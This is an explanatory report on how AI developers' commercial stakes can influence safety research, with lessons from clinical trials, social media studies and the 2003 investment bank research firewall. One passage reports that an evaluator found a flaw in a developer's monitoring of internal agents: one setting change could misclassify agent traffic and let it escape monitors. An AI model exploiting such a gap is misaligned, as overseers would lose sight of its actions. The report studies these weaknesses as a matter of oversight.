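# Organisational separation and sponsor influence on safety research at AI developers

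## What a separation between sponsor and research is meant to do

AI developers carry out, pay for or control access to much of the research on whether their systems are safe, and they earn their money by selling those systems. Medicine, tobacco research and investment banking have had to deal with similar conflicts of interest. The usual remedy is some form of separation, in which the people who stand to gain from a favourable result lose some or all of their say over the research.

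A sponsor is a company that stands to gain or lose from the result of research and that pays for it, employs the researchers or controls what they need. A company can therefore be a sponsor without paying anyone. *SPIRIT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, a guideline for clinical trial protocols, similarly treats free drugs, equipment and statistical services as indirect funding. An AI developer that gives researchers free access to a model is in much the same position as a drug company that donates the drugs for a trial.

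Sponsor influence is any change in what researchers study, find, write or publish that would not have occurred without the sponsor's interest. A company's request to correct a wrong number in a draft, or to cut a recipe for a pathogen, does not count if a reader with no stake would have asked for the same thing. Influence need not be intentional. It usually makes the product look better, but it can also make it look worse. Hiscott (2025), in *Smokescreen*, an opinion piece that compares AI firms with the tobacco industry, concedes that the comparison has limits because some leading figures in AI openly stress the dangers of what they build. She adds a cynical reading, that they do so to present themselves as the only people able to manage the danger. A study that exaggerates a risk for that reason is also a product of sponsor influence.

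An organisational separation is any arrangement that takes decisions about research away from people with a commercial stake in its result. A separation within one company is called a firewall, and consists of rules on reporting lines, pay and contact between the commercial unit and the research unit. Under separated funding, either the sponsor pays a body that chooses projects without the sponsor's involvement, or the researchers refuse the sponsor's money altogether.

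Safety research includes tests of dangerous capabilities, such as whether a model can find and exploit security holes; alignment research, which studies whether models do what their developers intended and how to train them to do so; and studies of social and economic harm. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, combines several of these in its Anthropic Institute, which has a team that stress-tests models, a team that studies how people use AI and a team of economists. The commercial stake differs by type of research. A capability test can delay a release, while a study of job losses is more likely to damage the company's reputation or lead to regulation.

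Developers' share of this research depends on whether one counts papers or citations. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) collected 1,178 papers on AI safety and reliability from January 2020 to March 2025. Five companies accounted for 383 of them and six American universities for 795. But Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each had far more citations for this work than any one of the universities.

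### The stages at which a sponsor can act

A sponsor can influence how a study's question is chosen, how the test is designed, how the data are obtained and analysed, and how the result is written up, published and later used by others. This takes little pressure, as an invented case shows.

Suppose a developer plans to sell its model to a pharmacy chain as an assistant that answers customers' questions about medicines, and its own safety team has to test it. The team chooses to study single questions rather than long conversations because the product group already has a test set for those and the launch is eleven weeks away. It compares the model with last year's model rather than with a pharmacist. One researcher insists on studying long conversations too and asks for the logs of a pilot in three shops. The product group provides them but withholds the conversations that shop staff had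 flagged, citing privacy. Even in the remaining logs, the model recommends a dangerous combination of medicines in 6 conversations out of 100, which makes it unsafe for the planned product.

The team then rechecks the six cases, decides that two are ambiguous and reports four. Nobody rechecks the 94 conversations that looked fine. The team changes "dangerous" to "suboptimal" in the draft after a friendly comment from a colleague who has to show it to the head of sales. Legal review ends a month after the launch. By then the sales staff, who have never met the researchers, are telling pharmacies that the company's safety team tested the assistant, and quoting the score on single questions.

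Separating research from its sponsor is meant to limit influence that can arise even when nobody orders anyone to hide anything. Researchers may own shares in the company, need computing time next quarter and eat lunch with the people whose launch they might delay. Each decision about the research may have a respectable reason, so an outsider would find it hard to object to any one of them.

Companies in other industries have used similar but cruder methods to influence research. Legg, Hatchard and Gilmore (2021), in *The Science for Profit Model*, reviewed 68 works on eight industries, including tobacco, alcohol, pharmaceuticals and fossil fuels, and sorted what companies did into 64 specific strategies. These include funding "safe" research that distracts from a product's harms, controlling study design, suppressing unfavourable results, and creating front groups to repeat favourable ones.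 The review included only works that looked for such conduct, so it shows what companies can do but gives little evidence of how often they do it.

The choice of research question is the hardest stage for outsiders to police, because each resulting study may be sound. *Developing and evaluating an educational intervention on conflicts of interest* describes internal documents from 1959 to 1971 that show the sugar industry funding work on a vaccine against tooth decay, which drew attention away from efforts to reduce sugar consumption. *The intersections of industry with the health research enterprise* describes a later survey of projects sponsored by the food industry, which found that 40% dealt with lack of exercise and 10% with highly processed food.

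The evidence on how sponsors affect the choice of research questions is thinner for AI. Strauss and colleagues found that only 4% of the companies' papers dealt with high-stakes deployment issues such as persuasion, misinformation, medical and financial uses, or the companies' own legal liabilities. They attribute this neglect to commercial incentives. But the figure for the universities was 6%, so both groups mostly neglect these issues, and a shared lack of data or academic fashion could explain much of it.

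A sponsor can also hide its influence in a study's design. A 2006 overview of clinical trials, also cited in *The intersections of industry with the health research enterprise*, found that most industry-funded trials compared the company's drug with a placebo, another of the company's own drugs or a different dose of the same drug, rather than with a competitor's drug that might have done better. This helps explain why, as Bero (2018) points out in *Meta-research matters*, sponsored studies favour the sponsor more often than other studies do (the funding effect), yet look no worse on standard checks such as how the researchers randomised patients. She suspects unfair comparison doses and unpublished failures, which a reviewer cannot detect by inspecting the procedure of a single published trial.

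Influence is harder to document when nobody orders it. Heiss and Freiling (2026), in *Addressing social media platforms’ influence on academic research*, draw on work about gifts from drug companies to doctors. Small favours can create a sense of debt, which the recipient repays without noticing. Heiss and Freiling think that access to data, or a pleasant working relationship with a company's staff, can affect researchers in the same way.

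### Three positions for the researcher

Someone who studies the safety of a developer's models usually stands in one of three relations to it.

An in-house unit, a research team that the developer employs, has the most access to information. Anthropic says that its Institute has information that only the builders of frontier systems possess, and promises to report candidly on it. An in-house unit is also the most exposed to the developer's influence, since the developer hires and promotes its members and can close it. One of Anthropic's co-founders leads the Institute, which may give it more say inside the company but does not separate it from the company.

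An outside evaluator is an organisation that assesses a developer's systems or conduct but is not owned by the developer. Some charge the developer for this work. Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) defends this practice on the grounds that evaluators deserve fair pay, as in older industries, and says that Apollo generally asks its clients for the market rate until better mechanisms exist. Apollo refuses fees that depend on the outcome, as well as grants or investments from organisations it evaluates, and it removes staff with a financial interest in a developer from that developer's evaluation. These rules cover payment for a given job but not the prospect of future work, since a client that dislikes a report can hire a different evaluator next time.

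Other outside evaluators take no money from developers. METR, a nonprofit that studies whether developers might lose control of their most advanced AI agents, is funded by donations and turns down even those from employees of frontier AI companies. But the companies do give it access and large amounts of free model usage, so they are still sponsors in the sense above. METR acknowledged in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* that its need for good relations with companies had affected the design of the exercise and some judgement calls.

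### What a firewall and separated funding reach

The two measures act on different stages. The table shows what each can do if it works as designed. In the table, an approval right is a sponsor's power to stop a text or demand changes before publication.

| Stage | Firewall | Separated funding |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of question | Stops sales and product managers from setting the agenda; the company's leaders still can | Gives the choice to a body with no stake |
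| Design | Blocks instructions from the commercial unit | Blocks instructions from the company |
| Access to data and models | Little effect | Little effect |
| Analysis | Weakens the pull of pay and of colleagues on the product side | Weakens worry about the next grant |
| Writing | Keeps commercial staff away from drafts | Keeps the company away from drafts, unless an access agreement lets it in |
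| Publication | Works only if the unit can publish without the company's consent | Works only if no access agreement contains an approval right |
| Later use | No effect | No effect |

A firewall separates a company's research unit from its commercial unit, but the person who runs both still has a stake in the results. Separate funding avoids this problem but doesn't give researchers access to the company's internal data. A foundation can pay a researcher's salary for ten years and still be unable to give her the logs of a deployed model.

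Research on Facebook and Instagram in the 2020 American election shows how problems can arise at the two stages that neither measure covers, without anyone interfering with the analysis. According to Heiss and Freiling, the academics who worked with Meta took real precautions, including having an independent rapporteur observe the project. Some of the findings suggested that changing the platforms' algorithms altered what users saw but hardly changed their attitudes. However, Meta held the data, which limited other researchers' ability to replicate the work. It also emerged later that Facebook had made significant changes to its algorithm during the study, which the researchers acknowledged could have affected the results. Meta said in a statement that the studies were part of a growing body of research with little evidence that its platforms' key features alone cause harmful polarisation,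 and press headlines took a similar line.

### Access against independence

Cutting every tie between developers and the people who study them may leave researchers with little to study, because developers hold the models and the records of use, and employ most of the people who know how the systems work. Strauss and colleagues list what only the companies have, including conversation logs, safety incident reports and internal test results. Testing the public products is no substitute for this access. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025), which draws on a review of seven large developers, found that none fully protected outside researchers who test a model in good faith. Terms of service often forbade such tests, and companies sometimes suspended the accounts of people who reported flaws.

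Even outsiders who have permission to study a developer's AI cannot see some dangers. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) argues that the risks of a developer's own internal use of AI depend on permissions, monitoring and working habits that nobody can judge through a public interface. In its best example, a METR assessor with inside access found a flaw in Anthropic's monitoring of its internal agents. Changing one setting was enough to misclassify an agent's traffic, so the monitors would probably miss it.

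Researchers who have full control of their questions are still limited if they depend on others for equipment. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes authority over an evaluation's design from authority over the computing power, data, funding and model access it uses. In the twelve African evaluation projects it examines, control of the design without control of the resources never produced more than partial independence. The sample is small and includes no safety tests inside a large developer, but the distinction applies easily to such tests. The paper also says that independent evaluators must be able to repeat their tests and continue their work from year to year, and a separate group with no access can do neither.

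Close ties between assessors and developers also carry risks. Developers take part in outside assessments voluntarily, and *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) warns that assessors who want access to the next model may feel pressure to avoid findings that would annoy its developer. Charnock and colleagues mention that developers, for their part, worry about leaks of trade secrets and the discovery of improprieties that bring bad press or lawsuits. As long as assessments are voluntary, a company can avoid these risks by keeping evaluators out.

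The trade-off between independence and access is not fixed, though, and much of the practical work is in improving it. Charnock and colleagues want evaluators to have the same access as employees who do comparable work and to keep editorial control of their reports. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) proposes letting evaluators report insufficient evidence as a finding in its own right, so that a company cannot pass by withholding information. Law can go further by taking the decision about access away from the sponsor. The European Union's Digital Services Act already obliges very large online platforms to give vetted researchers internal data, although Heiss and Freiling cite early reports of platforms delaying or rejecting applications without clear reasons.

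The order of steps matters when setting up a separation. The first step is to choose a measure of influence and record how the research looks before the change, because without that record nobody can later tell whether the separation had any effect. The second is to settle who can appoint, dismiss and overrule the researchers. The third is to separate funding, since a unit with its own reporting line will still yield to the commercial side if that side pays for it. Influence can still pass through staff, data and drafts after that, so each needs its own rules. The last step is to use the original measure to check whether people follow the rules and whether the research has changed.

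## How to tell whether a sponsor has influenced research

People assessing how well research is separated from its sponsor rarely catch the sponsor changing a result. They usually have only the published studies, so they have to infer influence from differences between sponsored and unsponsored ones. They can compare how often the studies favour the product, how the methods score on standard checks, whether the conclusions match the numbers, what ties the authors have to companies and which questions the studies address. Each measure misses something, and none covers unpublished studies.

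### Comparing results by sponsor

Most of the evidence comes from medicine. Reports of clinical trials usually name the funder, and trials in one area are often similar enough to compare, as *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science* explains. Researchers can group every published trial of a class of drugs by funder and count how many in each group favour the drug.

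*Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues, 2017) pooled such comparisons for Cochrane, an organisation that publishes systematic reviews of medical evidence. The review covers 75 papers, which together compared more than 8,000 trials of drugs and medical devices, and expresses most differences as risk ratios. A risk ratio of 1.27 for favourable results means that if 50 out of 100 independent studies favour a product, about 64 out of 100 sponsored studies do. A confidence interval that includes 1 is compatible with no difference.

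| Sponsored studies compared with others | Risk ratio | 95% confidence interval | Papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favourable results on efficacy | 1.27 | 1.17 to 1.37 | 25 |
| Favourable results on harms | 1.37 | 0.64 to 2.93 | 4 |
| Favourable conclusions | 1.34 | 1.19 to 1.51 | 29 |
| Conclusions that agree with the results | 0.83 | 0.70 to 0.98 | 6 |
| Low risk of bias from blinding | 1.25 | 1.05 to 1.50 | 13 |

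Lundh and colleagues rated the quality of the evidence as moderate for efficacy results and low for conclusions. The four papers on harms are too few to show anything either way, which limits how well the review applies to safety research. Another 19 papers reported on the size of the drugs' effects, but too differently for the reviewers to pool them. The review therefore shows how often sponsored studies favour the sponsor but provides little evidence of how much they exaggerate.

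The ratio of 0.83 compares how often researchers' conclusions match their results in sponsored and independent studies. If they matched in 90 out of 100 independent studies, they would match in about 75 out of 100 sponsored ones. Someone assessing a study can check this without access to the sponsor by asking a reader to interpret the results without seeing the published conclusion, then comparing the two. The outcome depends on how strict the reader is. *Inadequate Reporting of Cointerventions, Other Methodological Factors, and Treatment Estimates*, a 2023 study of cardiovascular trials, found inconsistent reporting or interpretation in 14% of trials whose main result was not statistically significant. It cites another study that found such "spin" in 57% of abstracts and 67% of main texts, though in a different sample.

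Sponsored studies can reach more favourable conclusions even when they measure smaller benefits. *Nonindustry-Sponsored Preclinical Studies on Statins Yield Greater Efficacy Estimates Than Industry-Sponsored Studies* examined animal studies of statins, which lower cholesterol. Conclusions favoured the drug in 18 of 19 studies with industry sponsorship and 21 of 28 without it, but the studies without it measured larger benefits. Comparing only effect sizes would therefore have made the sponsored work look cautious.

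Sponsored studies look no worse on standard quality checks, as Bero, a co-author of the review, has pointed out. Lundh and colleagues found no difference in how researchers assigned patients to treatments or kept track of them, and sponsored studies did better on blinding (keeping patients or staff unaware of who receives which treatment). The reviewers concluded that there is an industry bias that the standard "risk of bias" tools cannot explain.

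The same thing can happen in reviews of other people's studies. *Relationship between Research Outcomes and Risk of Bias, Study Sponsorship* examined reviews of artificially sweetened drinks and body weight. Three of the four reviews sponsored by the sweetener industry had favourable results, compared with one of the 23 reviews without industry sponsorship. Most reviews in both groups had a high risk of bias, so a reader could not have used that rating to decide which ones to distrust. However, the estimate of the difference is imprecise because only four reviews were sponsored by the industry.

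### Whether the sponsor causes the difference

Company-sponsored studies might have more favourable results simply because companies pick better products to study. A drug company has little reason to pay for a large trial of a drug it expects to fail, whereas a public funder may want to test that drug.

*Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy* (Oostrom, 2024) compared trials that tested the same pairs of psychiatric drugs against each other but had different sponsors. A drug looked substantially more effective when its manufacturer had paid for the trial. Observable features of the trials did not explain the gap, but selective publication explained much of it. According to ScienceBlog, manufacturers' trials were more likely to be published if the manufacturer's drug had done well, and this pattern was weaker for other funders' trials. The sponsorship effect fell by 20% when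 Oostrom added some of the unpublished trials to her analysis.

The 2017 Cochrane review was still on Cochrane's website in August 2026, but its searches ended in 2015. An abstract for the Peer Review Congress, a conference on scientific publishing, provides newer evidence on a larger scale. It describes COMFIT, a database of 4,936 trials grouped so that commercially funded trials can be compared with others in the same meta-analysis. In a preliminary analysis of about a fifth of the data, the ratio of odds ratios was 0.90, with an interval from 0.84 to 0.96. By the usual convention in this field, a figure below 1 means that commercially funded trials report larger benefits. The difference is modest, and 35% of the trials in the database do not report who funded them.

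Some researchers find no effect, or doubt that there is one. The study of cardiovascular trials found a ratio of 1.01, which means no difference. But industry had funded 88% of the trials, and the remaining 12% were too few for a reliable comparison, according to the study. AI safety research could have the same problem if nearly everyone able to test the most advanced models works for a developer or depends on one for access.

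Roig-Loscertales (2026) argues in *Is there a funding bias in biomedical research?* that nobody has identified a clear mechanism by which industry money distorts results, and that industry influence is not a distinct form of bias. Oostrom's result partly supports this view, since selective publication is a familiar bias that also occurs without a sponsor. For someone judging an organisational separation, though, the cause of the bias matters more than its classification. If a company's unfavourable trials stay unpublished because of its commercial interest, the sponsor has influenced the evidence.

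### Studies that never appear

Selective publication can produce an effect about as large as the one in the Cochrane review even when every study is sound. Suppose a company sponsors 20 sound studies of its product, of which 10 favour it and 10 do not. If all 10 favourable studies are published but only 5 of the others are, 10 of the 15 published studies (67%) are favourable. If independent researchers carry out 20 equally sound studies with the same results and publish them all, 50% are favourable. The published sponsored studies are then 1.33 times as likely to be favourable as the independent ones, close to the review's ratio of 1.34 for favourable conclusions.

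More generally, if a share *p* of the studies favours the product and the company publishes a share *q* of the unfavourable ones, the ratio is 1 / (*p* + *q*(1 − *p*)). If *p* is one half, the company would have to withhold a little over four in ten of its unfavourable studies to produce the review's ratio of 1.27 for favourable results. Independent researchers also leave some disappointing studies unpublished, so the company would have to withhold more than that.

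To detect suppression, a reviewer needs to know which studies the researchers began. They could repeat every analysis in the 15 published papers and find every number correct without learning that five studies were missing.

The ratio is also a poor measure where most results are favourable anyway. If 18 of 20 studies favour the product and the company withholds the other two, the favourable share rises from 90% to 100%. The ratio is only 1.11, although the company has hidden every unfavourable result. Safety tests may often produce many reassuring results and a few alarming ones, so it makes sense to count the unfavourable results separately.

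Comparing how often trials fail to favour their sponsor can show a larger relative difference than comparing how often they favour it. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* found favourable results in 92% of trials funded by industry alone and 80% of those with mixed funding, a ratio of 1.15. The shares that did not favour the sponsor were 8% and 20% respectively, so such results were two and a half times as common with mixed funding.

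Statistics can sometimes reveal that researchers have reported results selectively. *Preregistration and Credibility of Clinical Trials* (Decker and Ottaviani, 2023) examined p-values from drug trials reported to ClinicalTrials.gov, a public registry of research on human volunteers. A p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one if the drug had no effect, and researchers usually call a result significant if its p-value is below 5%. Among trials that researchers had not registered in advance, there were abruptly more results just below 5% than just above it. Such a jump would be unlikely if researchers had reported every trial honestly.

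This method needs many results that use the same threshold, and many kinds of AI safety research probably could not supply them. It also cannot detect a study that a company stopped before anyone analysed the data. Advance registration deals with both problems more directly, because it creates a public record of a study before there is a result to hide. Oostrom thinks it may be an effective remedy for the bias she found.

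### Ties between researchers and companies

Readers can look at who has ties to the sponsor instead of comparing results. *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, a guideline for reporting randomised trials, recommends that researchers state the role funders had in a trial's design, conduct, analysis and reporting. In one of its examples, the drug company Merck had a role at every stage from study design to writing the report. Such a statement shows where the sponsor could have influenced the trial, but not whether the result would have been different without the sponsor.

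Disclosure also depends on researchers being willing to report their ties. The preprint *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research* (Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues, 2026) compared what researchers had declared in 295 papers on social media, from *Science*, *Nature*, *PNAS* and related journals, with public records of their ties to Meta, Google, Microsoft and X. A tie could be funding, a job or joint work with a company's employees in the years before publication. Only 20% of the papers mentioned a tie anywhere, but the records showed one for 49%. Of the 227 papers whose authors had explicitly declared no competing interests, 42% had a tie covered by the journal's disclosure rules.

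Editors and reviewers had industry ties as well. Editors with such ties handled about a third of the papers that had an academic editor, and none of the published papers disclosed this. Bak-Coleman and colleagues estimate that only one paper in five had no author, editor or reviewer with industry ties. This figure is less certain than the others because most reviewers are anonymous, and the researchers had to assume that these reviewers have ties as often as the few who gave their names.

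Even a thorough search of public records finds only some of the ties. When the researchers checked editors' CVs, they found that published papers and award lists had revealed only 14% of the years in which a company had funded an editor. A tie also does not necessarily mean influence. The count includes papers whose authors had worked with a company other than the one they were studying, and the researchers say they cannot tell whether ties make scientists prominent or prominent scientists attract ties.

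Counts of industry ties in AI research vary widely, largely because they measure different things. *Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024* (Bosten and Kleinberg, 2025) examined authors' employers in 58,687 papers on natural language processing. About 28% of the papers had at least one author from a company, with a peak of 36% in 2022. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (Gnewuch and Ruas, 2025) instead examined which companies authors thanked for funding in about 50,000 papers from ten AI conferences. The share with industry funding rose from 4% in 2016 to 11% in 2020, then fell to 9% in 2022. The paper also cites an earlier study of papers in leading journals on the ethical and social effects of AI, which found that 59% had at least one author with financial ties to large technology companies.

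The lowest of these figures is probably the least suitable for judging influence, since employees have little reason to thank their own employer for a grant. The database that Gnewuch and Ruas used also lacked NeurIPS, one of the largest AI conferences, so they had to replace it. They also found that 12% of industry-funded papers from 2018 to 2022 reached a high citation rate, compared with 4% of papers with public or non-profit funding. This shows that other researchers use industry-funded work a great deal, but not whether that work is more favourable to the companies.

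Bosten and Kleinberg note that the Association for Computational Linguistics, which runs the main conferences in their field, did not require authors to state conflicts of interest. They suggest a simple statement or checkbox at submission. *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026) comes with a more detailed checklist, on which authors disclose free computing power or model access, past jobs, shares in companies with an interest in language models, and relatives who work for such companies, whether or not they think any of this affected the research. One author disclosed a job at a bank, and another disclosed a public grant that paid about $70 for access to models. A form like this takes little work, and it covers the free access that many AI researchers depend on.

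### Which questions companies study

*The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (2025) describes how a company can shape a field by funding only scientists whose views and methods already suit it and then leaving them alone. Each scientist remains honest, but the company has changed how much work of each kind gets done.

To detect sponsor influence on the choice of topics, one has to compare the topics of sponsored and independent work. Among social media papers, Bak-Coleman and colleagues found that industry ties were unusually common in research on why users share false news and unusually rare in research on how the platforms themselves work. This pattern could have arisen because companies preferred to blame users, funded scientists who were already interested in users, or refused to give data to those interested in platforms. More than one of these explanations would count as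 sponsor influence, but they call for different remedies.

Strauss and colleagues made the most detailed comparison for AI safety. From 9,439 papers on generative AI, they selected 1,178 on safety and reliability using keyword searches and an OpenAI language model. The model also sorted the selected papers into eight categories by title and abstract. When a paper had authors from several institutions, they divided credit for it in proportion to the number of authors from each.

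By this count, safety made up a larger share of the companies' generative AI research (16%) than of the universities' (12%), so companies did not neglect safety in general. Their safety papers concentrated on alignment and testing models before release, while universities did more on ethics and bias. A separate keyword search of all the generative AI papers looked for topics that matter once people use a model. The table gives the results, with rates calculated from authorship-adjusted totals of 3,578 university papers and 1,527 company papers.

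| Topic | University papers | Company papers | University papers per 1,000 | Company papers per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical uses | 53 | 9 | 14.8 | 5.9 |
| Misinformation | 53 | 8 | 14.8 | 5.2 |
| Finance | 36 | 9 | 10.1 | 5.9 |
| Accuracy, including hallucinations | 28 | 24 | 7.8 | 15.7 |
| Behaviour, including persuasion and flattery | 16 | 6 | 4.5 | 3.9 |
| Advertising and hiring | 16 | 5 | 4.5 | 3.3 |
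| Disclosure, audits and standards | 15 | 7 | 4.2 | 4.6 |
| Copyright | 3 | 2 | 0.8 | 1.3 |

The gap between companies and universities comes almost entirely from medicine, misinformation and finance. Relative to their output, companies wrote about accuracy twice as often as universities, even though inaccurate answers expose them to lawsuits. Commercial incentives could explain this too, since customers want accurate models. But the same incentives would then explain both neglect and attention, so researchers would need to specify in advance which topics they expect a company to avoid.

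Companies may simply study what they are best placed to study. They build the models and have the computing power to train them in different ways, so they might naturally specialise in alignment and testing. Universities often have medical schools, which could account for much of the difference in medicine. This explanation works less well for research on the effects of models in everyday use. Only the companies have full records of that use, so they should dominate this research if access to data decided who studied what. Privacy law and the fear of lawsuits might keep them from publishing it. Strauss and colleagues also suggest that a long-standing concern with existential risk has shaped the companies' agenda.

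The method also has limitations. Strauss and colleagues excluded system cards, the reports that developers publish alongside new models and that often contain safety tests. They did not collect papers from the website of Meta, one of the five companies. Keyword searches miss papers that use different terms, and with only six or eight company papers on a topic, a few omissions could change the findings. Above all, the count cannot distinguish research that a company never did from research that it did but did not publish, and the paper cites press reports that Google DeepMind now publishes more slowly for competitive reasons.

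Many AI companies have published too little research for a comparison of topics or results to show whether a sponsor influenced it. A preprint by John Ioannidis and colleagues, covered by Herald Business in *Over half of AI unicorns have published zero research papers*, examined 317 AI companies valued at $1 billion or more and found that 166 had never led a published paper.

### What a good test needs

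A convincing test of whether organisational separation reduces sponsor influence would compare similar research with and without the separation, both before and after it began. It would also include studies that researchers started but never published. The best available test comes from investment banks, where researchers could compare reports on the same companies by analysts with and without a conflict of interest.

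Comparing one developer's research before and after a change is not enough to show what the change did. In an invented example, a developer gives its safety researchers their own budget and reporting line. The share of their reports containing a finding that counts against releasing a model rises from 10% in the two years before the change to 25% in the two years after. At similar developers that changed nothing, the share rises from 10% to 20% over the same period because newer models are more dangerous, so the separation might explain only 5 percentage points of the increase. If the developer used to shelve half of its alarming studies and now publishes all of them, even those 5 points may reflect a change in what it publishes, and the research itself may be no different.

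University researchers and non-profit evaluators are imperfect comparison groups for AI developers' safety research. They study many of the same risks, but often have less access, ask different questions and have some industry ties of their own. It would be better for teams with different funders to run the same test on the same models, as in Oostrom's approach. The bibliometric studies above compare authorship, funding, topics and citations, but not whether industry-tied papers reach more favourable findings about AI products.

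Published papers can be compared over time. Strauss and colleagues cover five years. Bosten and Kleinberg have released data that go back to 2000 and propose, as future research, using the data to compare researchers' work before and after they join a company. Such a study would have to allow for people who change jobs because their interests have already changed. Projects that managers turned down will not appear in published papers, so the record that a developer makes before a new separation should include them.

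A record of which studies were started is the hardest of these to obtain. The AI studies described here all start from published papers, and none uses a register like ClinicalTrials.gov. Developers could compile one from their existing project approvals, requests for computing time and agreements with outside evaluators. A developer could give an outside body a dated list of its safety studies before the results are known, with each study's question, its planned test and the person who can stop it. The list could stay confidential for as long as security requires. At the end of each year, the outside body would only need to ask what had happened to every study on the list.

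## Separating research from sales inside one company: the evidence from investment banks

A large investment bank earns fees by helping companies issue shares and bonds and buy other companies. It also employs analysts, who write reports for investors on many of the same companies' shares and usually recommend buying, holding or selling them. An honest recommendation to sell can annoy a company that pays the bank. Analysts are therefore in a similar position to safety researchers at an AI developer, since both publish assessments that can cost their employer money.

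In 2003 American regulators forced some of the largest banks to build a firewall between their research and investment banking businesses, while other banks had to follow only the less strict industry-wide rules. Researchers could therefore compare recommendations on the same companies from banks with and without the full firewall, before and after it was introduced.

### Why analysts favoured their banks' clients

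Affiliation bias is the extra optimism of bank analysts about companies that are clients of their own bank. Larocque's *Investment Banking Relationships and Analyst Affiliation Bias*, a summary of a study she wrote with two colleagues, attributes it to analysts writing favourable research to please the bank's existing clients and to win new ones.

The chairman of the Senate Banking Committee said at a hearing that court papers described "intense pressure" from investment bankers on analysts. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) accused Merrill Lynch of publishing reports on five internet companies that contradicted its analysts' negative private views, according to NYU Law's case record (2025).

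Some of the bias may have been sincere. A bank may seek a company's business because the bank's analyst already likes the company. Analysts may also hope for a job at a company they cover, and separating research from sales inside the bank does not remove that incentive.

Favourable research may not have brought the banks more business. In *Competing for Securities Underwriting Mandates*, Ljungqvist, Marston and Wilhelm examined 16,625 American share and bond offerings between December 1993 and June 2002 and found no evidence that aggressive recommendations helped banks win underwriting work. This does not show that the research was free of influence, because analysts can give in to pressure even when doing so gains their employer nothing.

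### What the 12 banks had to change

Ten banks joined the Global Research Analyst Settlement in April 2003, and two more joined later. The first ten agreed to pay roughly $1.4 billion without admitting or denying the allegations, as Posner reports for the law firm Cooley. This included $432.5 million for research by independent firms. Two well-known analysts also paid, Jack Grubman $15 million and Henry Blodget $4 million, and both were permanently banned.

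The banks also accepted the rules in the SEC's *Addendum A*. Research could not report to investment banking, directly or indirectly. The heads of both could report to the same executive only if that person had no direct responsibility for investment banking. Each bank had to hire an outside monitor, who checked compliance and reported to the regulators.

The 12 sanctioned banks and other banks had to follow new rules from two industry bodies, the National Association of Securities Dealers (NASD) and the New York Stock Exchange. The SEC approved these rules in May 2002 (Piorkowski, 2024, *Equity Research Departments’ Internal Review Policies and Analysts’ Information Production*). The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of July 2002 added limits on who could supervise analysts and evaluate their pay (Congressional Research Service, *Enron and Stock Analyst Objectivity*).

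| Matter | The 12 sanctioned banks | All firms |
|---|---|---|
| Supervision | Separate reporting lines for research and investment banking | No supervision of analysts by investment bankers |
| Pay | No link to investment banking revenue and no input from bankers; a committee reviews decisions | No input from bankers |
| Winning business | No analysts at sales pitches or investor roadshows | Similar ban on soliciting business |
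| Research budget | Senior management decides without bankers' input | No close equivalent |
| Choice of companies to cover | Bankers have no say | No close equivalent |
| Talks with bankers about deals | Only with a chaperone from the legal or compliance department | No close equivalent |
| Review of research | A committee reviews all rating changes and material changes in price targets | No close equivalent |
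| Independent research | Customers get research from at least three outside firms for five years | No close equivalent |
| Published record | Analysts' past ratings and forecasts | Share of the firm's ratings that are buy, hold or sell |

In 2010 the court removed several of the settlement's terms, including those on pay and on soliciting business, because the industry-wide rules offered comparable protection. The SEC (2010) noted that the sanctioned banks remained subject to important restrictions that applied only to them. The non-sanctioned banks therefore already had a partial firewall, and serve as a comparison group for the banks with the stricter one.

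### How much the bias fell

The most direct test, *Investment banking relationships and analyst affiliation bias* (Corwin, Larocque and Stegemoller, 2017), compared recommendations from sanctioned and non-sanctioned banks between 1998 and 2009. It used the "relative recommendation", which is the difference between a recommendation and the median from all analysts covering the same company. It counted a bank as affiliated with a company if the bank underwrote the company's shares or bonds or advised it on mergers. Most earlier studies had looked only at share issues.

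Suppose recommendations are scored from 1 ("strong sell") to 5 ("strong buy"). If the median analyst rates a retailer "hold" (3) and the analyst at the retailer's own bank rates it "buy" (4), that analyst's relative recommendation is +1. If every analyst rates it "buy" because the market is booming, that analyst's relative recommendation is zero.

The affiliation gap *G* is the average relative recommendation of affiliated analysts minus that of other analysts. The settlement's estimated effect is the change in *G* at the sanctioned banks minus the change in *G* at the others. If the gap falls from 0.25 to 0.05 at the sanctioned banks and from 0.25 to 0.23 at the others, the estimated effect is −0.20 − (−0.02), or −0.18. The subtraction removes effects shared by both groups, such as those from the end of the internet boom or the industry-wide rules.

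In the actual data, bias was strong in both groups before the settlement. Larocque reports that it then fell by as much as 81% at the sanctioned banks and had disappeared by the end of the period. It remained strong at the other banks, where affiliated analysts gave more positive and fewer negative recommendations. The 81% figure is the top of a range, not the typical fall. The data end just before the court relaxed the settlement in 2010, so the study tested the firewall only at its strictest.

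The measure removes optimism that analysts share, but conflicts of interest may have produced some of that optimism. If most of the analysts covering a company work for banks that want its business, the median is already too favourable. The study therefore shows that the sanctioned banks stopped rating their own clients more favourably than other analysts did, but not that their recommendations became sound. Institutional Investor's *After Regulators Cracked Down, Wall Street Banks Cleaned Up Their Research* describes a later study of analysts' top picks, which found better recommendations for institutional investors but not for retail investors.

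The bias that remained at the sanctioned banks came from analysts who had worked there before the settlement. Analysts who joined afterwards showed none, and average bias fell further as they replaced the earlier analysts. At the non-sanctioned banks, analysts were biased whether they joined before or after the settlement. Larocque thinks the sanctioned banks changed their culture, hiring or training.

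The firewall alone cannot explain why established and new analysts at the same bank behaved differently, because both worked behind it. Established analysts may have kept their habits, or their friendships with managers at companies they had covered for years. Much of the improvement took years. If a company moves an existing team behind a firewall, the team's work will probably not change at once.

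### Why the bias fell

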